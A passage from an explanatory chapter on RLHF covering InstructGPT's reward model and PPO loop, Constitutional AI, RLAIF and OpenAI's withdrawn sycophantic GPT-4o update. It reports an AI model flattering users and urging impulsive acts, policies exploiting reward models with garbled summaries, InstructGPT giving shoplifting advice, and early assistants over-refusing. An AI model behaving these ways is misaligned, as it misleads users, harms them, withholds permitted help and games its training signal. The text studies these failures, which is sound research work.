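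The estimated amount of noise also varies widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that 1.4% of labels are noisy in one common dataset and 48% in another, which is almost as many as random labeling would produce. The paper also notes that complex or ambiguous prompts cause more disagreement, so their labels are noisier. A reward model may therefore be much less reliable on some kinds of prompts than its overall accuracy suggests.

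Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the variance of the reward over the responses a policy is likely to give. If this variance is low, the policy gradient is small and training is slow, even if the reward model ranks every response correctly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance.

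Suppose reward models can give scores between −1 and 1. One gives gibberish −1, "Sydney." 0.9, "Canberra?" 0.95 and "Canberra." 1. Its ranking is perfect, but nearly the whole range separates answers from gibberish, which the policy never produces. Another gives "Sydney." 0, "Canberra." 0.9 and "Canberra?" 1, which puts the two right answers in the wrong order. Starting from the usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, training with the second model, though it is less accurate, raises the true average reward about ten times as fast at first. If training continued without a KL penalty, however, the policy would end up always answering "Canberra?", with a true reward of only 0.5.

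Razin and colleagues also prove that a reward model can separate one language model's likely responses well and another's poorly. Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy and exact gradients, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights agreed with the theory. Sharing one reward model among three policy sizes therefore needs testing, which Ouyang and colleagues did in their preliminary experiments.

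### Whose preferences these are

The labelers were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and Ouyang and colleagues do not claim to have captured human values in general. Of the 19 labelers who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. OpenAI selected labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts, with a loose cutoff of 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking.

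The researchers wrote the labelers' instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers also had influence because they supplied the prompts, and their interests can differ from those of the people who use their products. A company might, for example, want a chatbot that keeps people on its site as long as possible. Labelers couldn't see what a prompt was for and had to guess what its writer wanted. The customers were also an unusual group, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

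The labelers' priorities also changed between training and evaluation. When producing training data, they were instructed to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, they were instructed to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases. They could still prefer a much more helpful response if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

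Ouyang and colleagues say they care most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but training for them would have required deciding when the model should refuse. Different products need different limits, and a model that learns to refuse may also turn down innocent requests. They left these decisions to later work, so InstructGPT still gave harmful advice. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it suggested targeting less busy areas and switching bar codes. Its reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had been told to put helping the user above preventing harm.

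When labelers disagree, the reward model gives each response a single score that reflects the balance of their choices. Ouyang and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable. For example, they suggest giving a minority group's judgements more weight when a text mainly affects that group. They also propose models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, but somebody would still have to decide which groups to include, and the models could affect people outside those groups.

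### Rewarded for hedging

InstructGPT sometimes hedges when a plain answer would do. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, then listed the factors involved and a few possible outcomes, although the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. Ouyang and colleagues suspect the hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about the limits of one's knowledge. Labelers may then have preferred responses that hedged, and the reward model may have learned to score hedging highly whether or not there was real doubt.

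They did not test this explanation, and research on other data finds the opposite preference. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined four datasets behind an open reward model. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The gap in the reward model's scores was much larger. For questions about capital cities, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), every reward model tested gave higher scores to responses that stated high confidence.

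These results don't refute the suspicion about InstructGPT, because its labelers had their own instructions. If the suspicion is right, the same method can produce too much hedging or too little, depending on what labelers learn to reward. A bias against uncertainty harms users because they cannot see how sure the model is. When Zhou and colleagues tested people with difficult questions about capitals, they relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, as often as on answers that expressed certainty. When an answer expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look it up instead.

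## InstructGPT: the PPO training loop and the results

OpenAI trained InstructGPT against its reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed this policy-gradient method for simulated robots and Atari games. PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and limits how far a single batch of experience can move the policy.

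### One iteration

Ouyang and colleagues repeated the following cycle:

1. A program draws 512 prompts from the collection.
2. The policy writes a response to each prompt. It samples at temperature 1, so it draws each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.
3. The reward model scores each finished response.
4. The program subtracts a KL penalty at every token, with β = 0.02.
5. The program estimates each token's advantage with the help of a value function, a network that predicts the reward still to come.
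6. It splits the 512 responses at random into 8 minibatches of 64 and updates the weights after each minibatch.
7. The updated policy starts again with new prompts.

Each response is one episode, and a full run had 256,000 episodes. With 512 episodes per iteration, the run took 500 iterations and 4,000 updates. The collection held 31,144 prompts, so each prompt was used about 8 times, and the policy generated a new response each time.

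Two further settings kept the run steady. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, started at a tenth of its full value and rose over the first 10 iterations. The team also smoothed out the effect of single updates by keeping a moving average of the weights, in which each new version counted for 0.8%.

### Four networks

A PPO run involves four language models, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, explains. For the largest InstructGPT they were:

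| Network | Weights | What it does | Updated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 175 billion | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Reference model | 175 billion | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | No |
| Reward model | 6 billion | Scores each finished response | No |
| Value function | 6 billion | Predicts the reward still to come at each token | Yes |

The policy and the reference model start out identical, so the penalty is zero at first. Together the four networks have 362 billion weights. With the smallest policy, which has 1.3 billion weights, the total is 14.6 billion, of which the reward model and value function account for 12 billion.

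Ziegler and colleagues had used one network as both policy and value function. Stiennon and colleagues used two separate networks, because training the value function in a shared network could damage the pretrained policy early in the run. Separate networks use more memory, so later algorithms often drop the value function.

The reward model stayed fixed throughout a run, unlike the predictor in the Atari experiments, which people kept correcting. The policy could therefore learn to exploit the reward model's errors. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this risk by having labelers rank some responses from earlier PPO models, although most of the ranked responses came from SFT models.

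### From one score to every token

A response can be up to 1,000 tokens long, but the reward model gives it only one score. In the reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation system described in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), the program reads this score at the end-of-text marker. The reward model also outputs numbers at earlier tokens, but it was not trained to make them meaningful. In one summary, several of these numbers were below −4, while the final score was 0.65. A summary that never reached an end marker got a fixed score of −1, which also discouraged the language model from running on.

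The KL penalty, in contrast, applies at every token. Suppose training has raised the probability of "Canberra" from 0.5 to 0.8, and that of the full stop after it from 0.6 to 0.75. The rewards for the three tokens of "Canberra." are then

−0.02 × log(0.8/0.5) = −0.0094,

−0.02 × log(0.75/0.6) = −0.0045,

and 1 for the end marker, whose probability hasn't changed. The response has become twice as likely at a cost of only 0.014. But the cost adds up over a long response. If each token of a 300-token answer has become 1.5 times as likely, the penalty is 2.4.

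A large gain in the reward model's score can still outweigh such a penalty. In two of Huang and colleagues' runs with 1-billion-weight models, the policy moved about 50 and 85 nats from its starting point. With their β of 0.05, the penalties were about 2.5 and 4.25. Even after subtracting these, both runs had higher rewards than the others. PPO had maximised the reward it was given, but that reward was a poor measure of summary quality. The two runs' summaries contained strings of words without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time.

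### The value function and the advantage

The answer "Canberra?" gets a reward of 0.5, slightly more than the average of 0.4, so giving all its tokens equal credit would reinforce the question mark as much as the correct city. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues address this credit assignment problem in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). They use a value function to estimate, before the reward arrives, how good an action was.

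Under the original policy, and leaving out the small KL penalty, the average reward to come is, as before, 0.4 at the start, 0.8 after "Canberra" and 1 after the full stop. After a question mark it is 0.5. If V(s) is the predicted reward to come from text s, the change in expectations at token t is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

where r_t is any reward received at that token. "Canberra" has a δ of 0.4, the full stop 0.2 and the question mark −0.3. The end marker has a δ of 0, because it only brings the reward that the value function already expected.

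Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines each token's δ with those of the tokens after it:

Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

The general formula also discounts later terms by γ, but InstructGPT uses no discount. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the later changes count:

| Token | λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra", followed by a full stop | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
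| The full stop | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| "Canberra", followed by a question mark | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| The question mark | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage estimate is the final reward minus the prediction at that token. The estimate for "Canberra" then depends on the punctuation that follows. It is 0.60 in six cases out of ten and 0.10 in the other four, which averages to the true advantage of 0.40. With λ = 0, the estimate is 0.40 every time.

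But this works only if the value function is accurate. Suppose it wrongly predicts 0.3 after "Canberra". With λ = 0, the right word has an advantage of −0.1, and training makes it less likely however often the model samples it. With λ = 1, the error has no effect on the estimate for "Canberra". With λ = 0.95, the estimate averages about 0.375, close to the true value. In their 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise, because more samples reduce noise but a biased estimate can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

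Ouyang and colleagues don't report their λ, but Huang and colleagues used 0.95. With that value, a δ at the last token of a 100-token answer has a weight of only 0.006 in the first token's advantage estimate, so the estimates for early tokens depend almost entirely on the value function's predictions. PPO trains the value function to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the returns that followed. Huang and colleagues found that the trained value function works much like a reward model for individual tokens.

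Advantages also change as the policy improves. Once the probabilities of "Sydney.", "Canberra." and "Canberra?" are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the average reward is 0.7. The reward for "Canberra?" is still 0.5, so the advantage of the whole answer has fallen from 0.1 to −0.2. Training therefore makes "Canberra?" slightly more likely at first and less likely later.

### The probability ratio and the clip

The policy writes all 512 responses before the first update. After the first minibatch, its probabilities have changed, but the other 448 responses still come from the old version. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

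w = π(y | x) / π_old(y | x),

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. A response that has become twice as likely counts twice as much, because the new policy would have produced it twice as often. In symbols,

Σ π(y) A(y) = Σ π_old(y) w(y) A(y).

The program only has to store the old probabilities, so it does not need a fifth network. Before the first update, w is 1 everywhere, so the gradient of wA is the ordinary policy gradient.

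Maximising wA without a limit is risky. If the sampled answer is "Canberra.", with an advantage of 0.6, every increase in its probability raises wA, all the way to certainty. In a real model the advantage is a noisy estimate, and it describes how the response compares with the old policy's other responses. PPO therefore maximises

min( wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

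If the probability of "Canberra." rises from 0.30 to 0.39, the ratio is 1.3 and wA is 0.78. The clipped term is 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72, and the minimum of the two is 0.72. The objective reached this value when the probability was 0.36 and has been flat since, so this response no longer contributes to the gradient. The same rule gives different results when the probability moves the wrong way:

| Response | Advantage | Probability | wA | Clipped term | Objective | Effect on the response |
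|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra." | 0.6 | 0.30 → 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | None |
| "Canberra." | 0.6 | 0.30 → 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.42 | Raises its probability |
| "Sydney." | −0.4 | 0.50 → 0.35 | −0.28 | −0.32 | −0.32 | None |
| "Sydney." | −0.4 | 0.50 → 0.65 | −0.52 | −0.48 | −0.52 | Lowers its probability |

Taking the minimum lets PPO correct mistakes. Once a good response has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further no longer increases the objective. But if an update accidentally makes a good response less likely, the gradient still pushes its probability back up.

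In these examples the whole response is one action, but in language models PPO applies the ratio and the clip to each token, using that token's own advantage.

The probability of "Canberra." can still rise past the clip's limit of 0.36, because all responses share the same weights and an update that makes "Sydney." less likely can also make "Canberra." more likely. The limit also resets with each batch, so if the probability of "Canberra." rose by 20% in every iteration, it would go from 0.30 to about 0.90 in six. The clip therefore limits how fast the policy changes, while the KL penalty discourages it from ending up far from the reference model.

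Earlier robot experiments with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limited each update with an explicit constraint on the KL divergence. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* presents the clip as a simpler substitute that needs only a few changes to ordinary policy-gradient code. More specifically, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) says the clip approximates TRPO's limit without second-order methods, which require information about the curvature of the objective.

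Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and 0.74 with the best setting of a KL penalty on each update. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task the trained policy did much worse than a random one.

These policies were tiny networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and they trained on each batch several times. InstructGPT used each response for only one update. In the first of the 8 minibatches, every ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect, and the policy has had only seven small updates before the last. The clip probably mattered less for InstructGPT than in the robot tasks or in Huang and colleagues' system, which went through each batch four times. Later experiments on learning algorithms address whether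 language models need PPO's components at all.

### The alignment tax

Training on customers' prompts made the model worse at some other tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. OpenAI feared that developers would be less likely to adopt alignment methods that make models worse at tasks people care about.

The table gives scores for the 175-billion-weight models when the prompt includes worked examples. "PPO" is the version trained as described so far, and "PPO-ptx" is a version with an added remedy.

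| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that require reasoning about a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English translation, in BLEU | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation, % correct | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO-ptx mixes ordinary language-model training into reinforcement learning. For each minibatch, the program computes the PPO gradient and then the gradient for predicting text from GPT-3's pretraining data. It multiplies the second gradient by 27.8 and adds the two. The combined objective is

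E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ) ] + 27.8 E[ log π(z) ],

where z is a pretraining text. The team used eight pretraining texts for every response, or about two million in all. Unless they specify otherwise, Ouyang and colleagues use the name InstructGPT for the PPO-ptx models.

Increasing the KL penalty, which also keeps the model close to its starting point, worked less well than adding the pretraining term. The team tested this on a 1.3-billion-weight policy, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model and no pretraining text. They raised β as high as 2, 100 times the usual setting, but the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered and the reward fell sharply. With the pretraining term, any coefficient of 20 or more reversed the losses on both benchmarks, and the coefficient they chose reduced the reward only slightly.

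The difference probably arises because the two terms apply to different text. The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the policy's responses to customers' prompts, where it opposes changes that earn a higher reward. If customers seldom ask for translations from French, the penalty does little to preserve that skill. The pretraining term covers a much wider range of text and leaves the responses to customers' prompts freer to change.

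The KL penalty still helped even when training included pretraining text. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

PPO-ptx was only a partial remedy. At the largest model size, it scored 15.2 on DROP without worked examples in the prompt, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. Reinforcement learning may not have caused this gap, because the SFT baseline scored just 15.8. Longer training also removed some of the benefit. When the team doubled the number of episodes for the 1.3-billion-weight model, its scores on DROP and SQuAD started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

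Adding pretraining text to PPO training (PPO-ptx) also lowered the smallest model's score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. An automatic grader marked 31% of the smallest GPT-3's answers as true, compared with 55% for PPO and 30% for PPO-ptx. Web text contains the same misconceptions, so training on it may have undone the gain from PPO. In the largest model the difference was small, with 76% for PPO and 71% for PPO-ptx, against 28% for GPT-3.

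### What labelers preferred

Labelers compared each model's responses to the test prompts with those of the largest SFT model, which Ouyang and colleagues chose as the baseline because its performance was near the middle. Labelers liked PPO's responses best, followed by those of SFT, GPT-3 with a helpful prompt, and GPT-3 without one. Adding the pretraining text made little difference to the preferences.

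This order gives a rough idea of what each stage contributes. The helpful prompt was a passage with examples, placed before the customer's request. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best prompt, and the final choice was based on the reward model's scores. The prompt improved on plain GPT-3 without any further training, so GPT-3 already had some ability to follow instructions. SFT improved on prompting by training the model to imitate demonstrations, and PPO improved on SFT by using the rankings.

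In direct comparisons, labelers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT

- to those of GPT-3 85% of the time,
- to those of GPT-3 with the helpful prompt 71% of the time,
- to those of the SFT model 73% of the time.

The last two figures are too close to separate SFT from prompted GPT-3, although the common yardstick puts SFT ahead. The 73% can't be credited to PPO alone, because InstructGPT also benefited from the labelers' rankings, while the SFT baseline had learned only from demonstrations. The comparison shows the combined effect of the rankings and reinforcement learning, and another algorithm might have used the same rankings equally well.

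The test prompts had been written for earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the evaluation with prompts customers had sent to GPT-3. The results were similar, though the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had produced some.

Labelers even preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-weight GPT-3. But the smaller model did worse on tests of capability. Without worked examples, it scored 55% on HellaSwag and 25.8 BLEU on French–English translation, compared with 78% and 38.9 for GPT-3. On customers' requests, doing what the prompt asked evidently mattered more than the larger model's additional knowledge and skill.

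### Facts, toxicity and bias

Some tasks, such as summarising a text, require answers that use only information in the prompt. Labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's responses to such tasks and 41% of GPT-3's. They also found that InstructGPT obeyed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3, and that its responses were more suitable for a customer assistant. These figures combine models of all sizes.

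An automatic grader judged 69% of the largest InstructGPT's answers on TruthfulQA to be both true and informative, against 25% of GPT-3's. The gap narrowed to 32% against 24% when the prompt included sample questions and answers and told the models to say "I have no comment" unless they were certain. PPO models followed this instruction by declining to answer more often, which is truthful but uninformative.

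Toxicity depended even more on the instructions. The team had the models continue sentence openings from a public collection, and a program rated the continuations for toxicity. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3, but without that request it had no advantage. When asked for maximally biased and offensive language, the largest InstructGPT averaged a toxicity score of 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3. The reward model had learned from labelers who put helpfulness to the user first, which helps explain why training also made the model better at obeying harmful requests.

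The SFT model was the least toxic in the human ratings, but labelers liked its continuations least. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have written very short or degenerate text. A model can therefore get a low toxicity score by writing less.

To measure bias, the team used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and scored how evenly the model divided its probability between the two, with 1 meaning no preference. On a set of pairs about social stereotypes, InstructGPT and GPT-3 both scored 0.41. Telling the models to be respectful lowered InstructGPT's score to 0.24 and GPT-3's to 0.36, so both became less even-handed by this measure. But the measure doesn't distinguish a preference for the stereotype from a preference against it. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern and suspect that the instructed models were more certain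 of their choices.

InstructGPT also had trouble with requests that set several constraints at once, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France, and it could fail to write a summary with an exact number of sentences. Both tasks require the model to keep track of conditions across the whole response, and training on labelers' preference for answers that follow instructions doesn't teach it to do this reliably.

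### The cost

For the largest model, PPO-ptx took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 4.9 for SFT and 3,640 for pretraining. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for one day. Data collection and experimental runs also cost only a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks of OpenAI's customers, further work on alignment was a better investment than a larger model.

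Processing the pretraining text may have used most of the 60 petaflop/s-days. If each of the two million texts filled the model's context of about 2,000 tokens, the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives about 50 petaflop/s-days for that text. The reinforcement learning itself would then have used only the remainder.

### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

The first InstructGPT models available to customers were not the PPO models from the paper. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong post, corrects the common belief that OpenAI used RLHF to train the API models text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. According to OpenAI's model index, cited in comments on the post, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model responses that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. It trained the successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO. The earlier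 models' behavior is therefore weak evidence about the effects of PPO, although human judgements shaped those models too.

OpenAI (2022) stated the connection with ChatGPT more directly in the post that introduced the chatbot, writing that it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT", with slight differences in how it collected the data. It started with a model from the GPT-3.5 series. For SFT, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, using suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogues.

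To collect rankings, OpenAI had trainers talk to the chatbot. It then picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It trained reward models on the rankings, used them to train the chatbot with PPO, and repeated the process several times. The task had changed from single requests to conversations, but trainers still ranked alternatives for one message at a time.

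The same post traces several of ChatGPT's faults to its training. The chatbot was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, and partly because of overoptimisation. It sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check them against. Demonstrations could also mislead the model, because trainers wrote them from their own knowledge and the ideal answer depends on the model's. Training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could have answered correctly.

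These statements describe the original ChatGPT of 2022. OpenAI later added a note to the post that ChatGPT "has evolved substantially since then", so the InstructGPT recipe is not a reliable guide to how OpenAI trained later versions.

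## Constitutional AI and the withdrawn GPT-4o update: changing the source of the reward

In April 2022, Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, described its own RLHF assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Like OpenAI, which had made InstructGPT its default three months earlier, Anthropic used PPO and a reward model fitted to human comparisons, but it also trained the assistant to avoid harm. By December, Anthropic had replaced the human judgements about harm with a language model's. In April 2025, OpenAI changed the reward for GPT-4o by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals. It withdrew the new version within days because the model flattered people.

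### Separate comparisons for help and harm

Crowdworkers talked to a model, usually one with 52 billion weights, which offered two responses at each turn. Some workers asked for help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest response. Others tried to provoke harmful text and picked the more harmful response, which let the researchers explore how badly the model could behave. When training the reward model, the researchers treated the response these workers rejected as the better one.

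A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Training on a mixture worked better, but many early policies were still so cautious that they recommended therapy to anyone who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues explain that a refusal such as "I can't answer that" already scores near the top on harmful prompts and is easier to learn than being helpful. The workers had also steered every provocative conversation towards the worse response, so the data contained few examples of good replies later in such conversations. The group partly solved the problem by changing the task to include a larger share of ordinary requests during reinforcement learning.

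For about five weeks, the group gave its latest policies to the crowdworkers, added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week. This supplied comparisons between good responses, which the earlier data lacked. To rule out the effect of having more data, the researchers trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each, one set almost entirely from the original model and the other a mixture from all stages of the project. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

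The labels were noisy. Workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, and Anthropic had not selected the workers for such agreement.

### Reward and the square root of the KL divergence

In these runs the reward rose almost in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account does not explain. Bai and colleagues offer an explanation based on small changes. Suppose training changes the reference model's probabilities by amounts proportional to a small number δ. The KL divergence is at its minimum, zero, when δ = 0, so it grows in proportion to δ². The average reward, Σ π(y) r(y), changes in proportion to δ, because nobody had optimised the reference model for this reward. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL.

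For the best policies under a KL penalty, the gain is approximately

√(2V × KL),

where V is the variance of the reward under the reference model. In the capital-city example, V is 0.3 × 1² + 0.2 × 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.19, so the gain should be about 0.62 √KL. The actual ratio of the gain to √KL is 0.63 for β = 1, 0.62 for β = 0.5 and 0.55 for β = 0.1. It drops in the last case because the policy already answers "Canberra." almost every time and has little reward left to gain.

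Bai and colleagues speculate that as long as the relation holds, training may only be selecting among behaviours the model already has. They also trained two reward models on separate halves of the data and optimised a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the other reward model began to give the policy lower scores, a sign of overoptimisation.

### Written principles for harmlessness

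In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced human labels for harm with 16 short principles written in plain English. Anyone can read these principles to see what is being rewarded, which nobody could summarise from tens of thousands of labels. Developers can also change a principle without collecting new labels. The group chose the principles ad hoc for research and thought a wider set of people should help write later ones.

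Constitutional AI first changes the agent. A model trained only to be helpful answers a provocative prompt, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. The researchers generated four revisions for each prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on these and on ordinary helpful answers. Reinforcement learning started from the fine-tuned model.

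| Part | RLHF for comparison | Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Provocative prompts and ordinary requests | The same prompts |
| Agent | A pretrained model | A model fine-tuned on its revised answers |
| Reward function | A reward model fitted to human comparisons for help and harm | A reward model fitted to human comparisons for help and AI comparisons for harm |
| Learning algorithm | PPO | PPO with the same settings |

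### How an AI judgement becomes a label

To compare two responses, a program puts the conversation, a principle and the responses, marked (A) and (B), into one text that ends with "The answer is:". One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely ...". A pretrained language model assigns probabilities to (A) and (B) as the next part of the text. If these are 0.2 and 0.6, with the rest spread over other tokens, the program divides each by their sum, 0.8, so the label is 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B.

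The reward model trains on this label with the loss

−0.25 log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.75 log σ(r_B − r_A),

which is smallest when σ(r_B − r_A) is 0.75, or when B's score is higher by log 3 = 1.1. With a hard label of 0 and 1, the loss would keep falling however far apart the scores moved. Soft labels gave much better results, probably because the language model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated: of the judgements it made with 75% confidence, about three-quarters were right.

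Letting the model reason in writing before it chose made its judgements more accurate, but it then usually gave one option a probability close to 1. Bai and colleagues then limited the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the largest reward gap a label could imply was log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Without this limit, the trained assistants gave more extreme responses.

The final reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harm. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant significantly more harmless than the one trained with human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and it hardly ever evaded a question. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels' source, because the two assistants also started from different models. In addition, the crowdworkers who compared the assistants were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless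 responses, whereas those who produced the human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

With too much training on the new reward, the assistant became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its replies to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the responses seemed to improve.

### The same comparisons with human and AI labels

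Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They took existing pairs of responses and trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels from a large version of PaLM 2, a Google language model. Both policies started from the same small PaLM 2 model and trained using REINFORCE with a baseline.

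AI judges can favour a response because of its position, so the large model judged every pair in both orders and the program averaged the results. If a response gets a probability of 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, its label is 0.6. People then evaluated the trained policies:

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels | SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% | – |
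| Helpful responses preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% | – |
| Responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, so neither kind of label was clearly better. Lee and colleagues estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Combining the two did not improve on human labels alone.

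They also tried training without a reward model. During reinforcement learning, a small PaLM 2 model rated each response from 1 to 10, and the program averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 9 a probability of 0.2, the rating is 7.7. People preferred this version's summaries 60% of the time over those from a version that used a reward model trained on the same small model's labels. Using a general-purpose model directly also avoids the problem of a reward model becoming outdated as the policy changes.

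### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, meaning that the model seeks approval or agrees with the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model, to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version.

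OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines many reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's final behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data.

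OpenAI is certain that it added the signal but only suspects what effect it had. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have caused the flattery. It believed these changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a general effect. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was less cautious and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the weights of the reward signals, describes the primary signal or reports a training run without the user-feedback signal, so how much that signal contributed remains unknown.

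The capital-city example shows how two changes can pass separate tests and fail together. Suppose the user has said that the capital is Sydney, and a new signal for pleasing the user adds 0.6 to the reward for "Sydney.", nothing for "Canberra." and 0.3 for the hesitant "Canberra?". The table gives the best policies for β = 0.5:

| Reward | "Sydney." | "Canberra." | "Canberra?" |
|---|---|---|---|
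| Starting probabilities | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Original reward only | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| With one such signal | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| With two such signals | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Training on either signal alone makes the wrong answer less common than it was at the start, but training on both makes it more common, even though the original reward is still included and is higher for "Canberra."

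### Why the tests missed it

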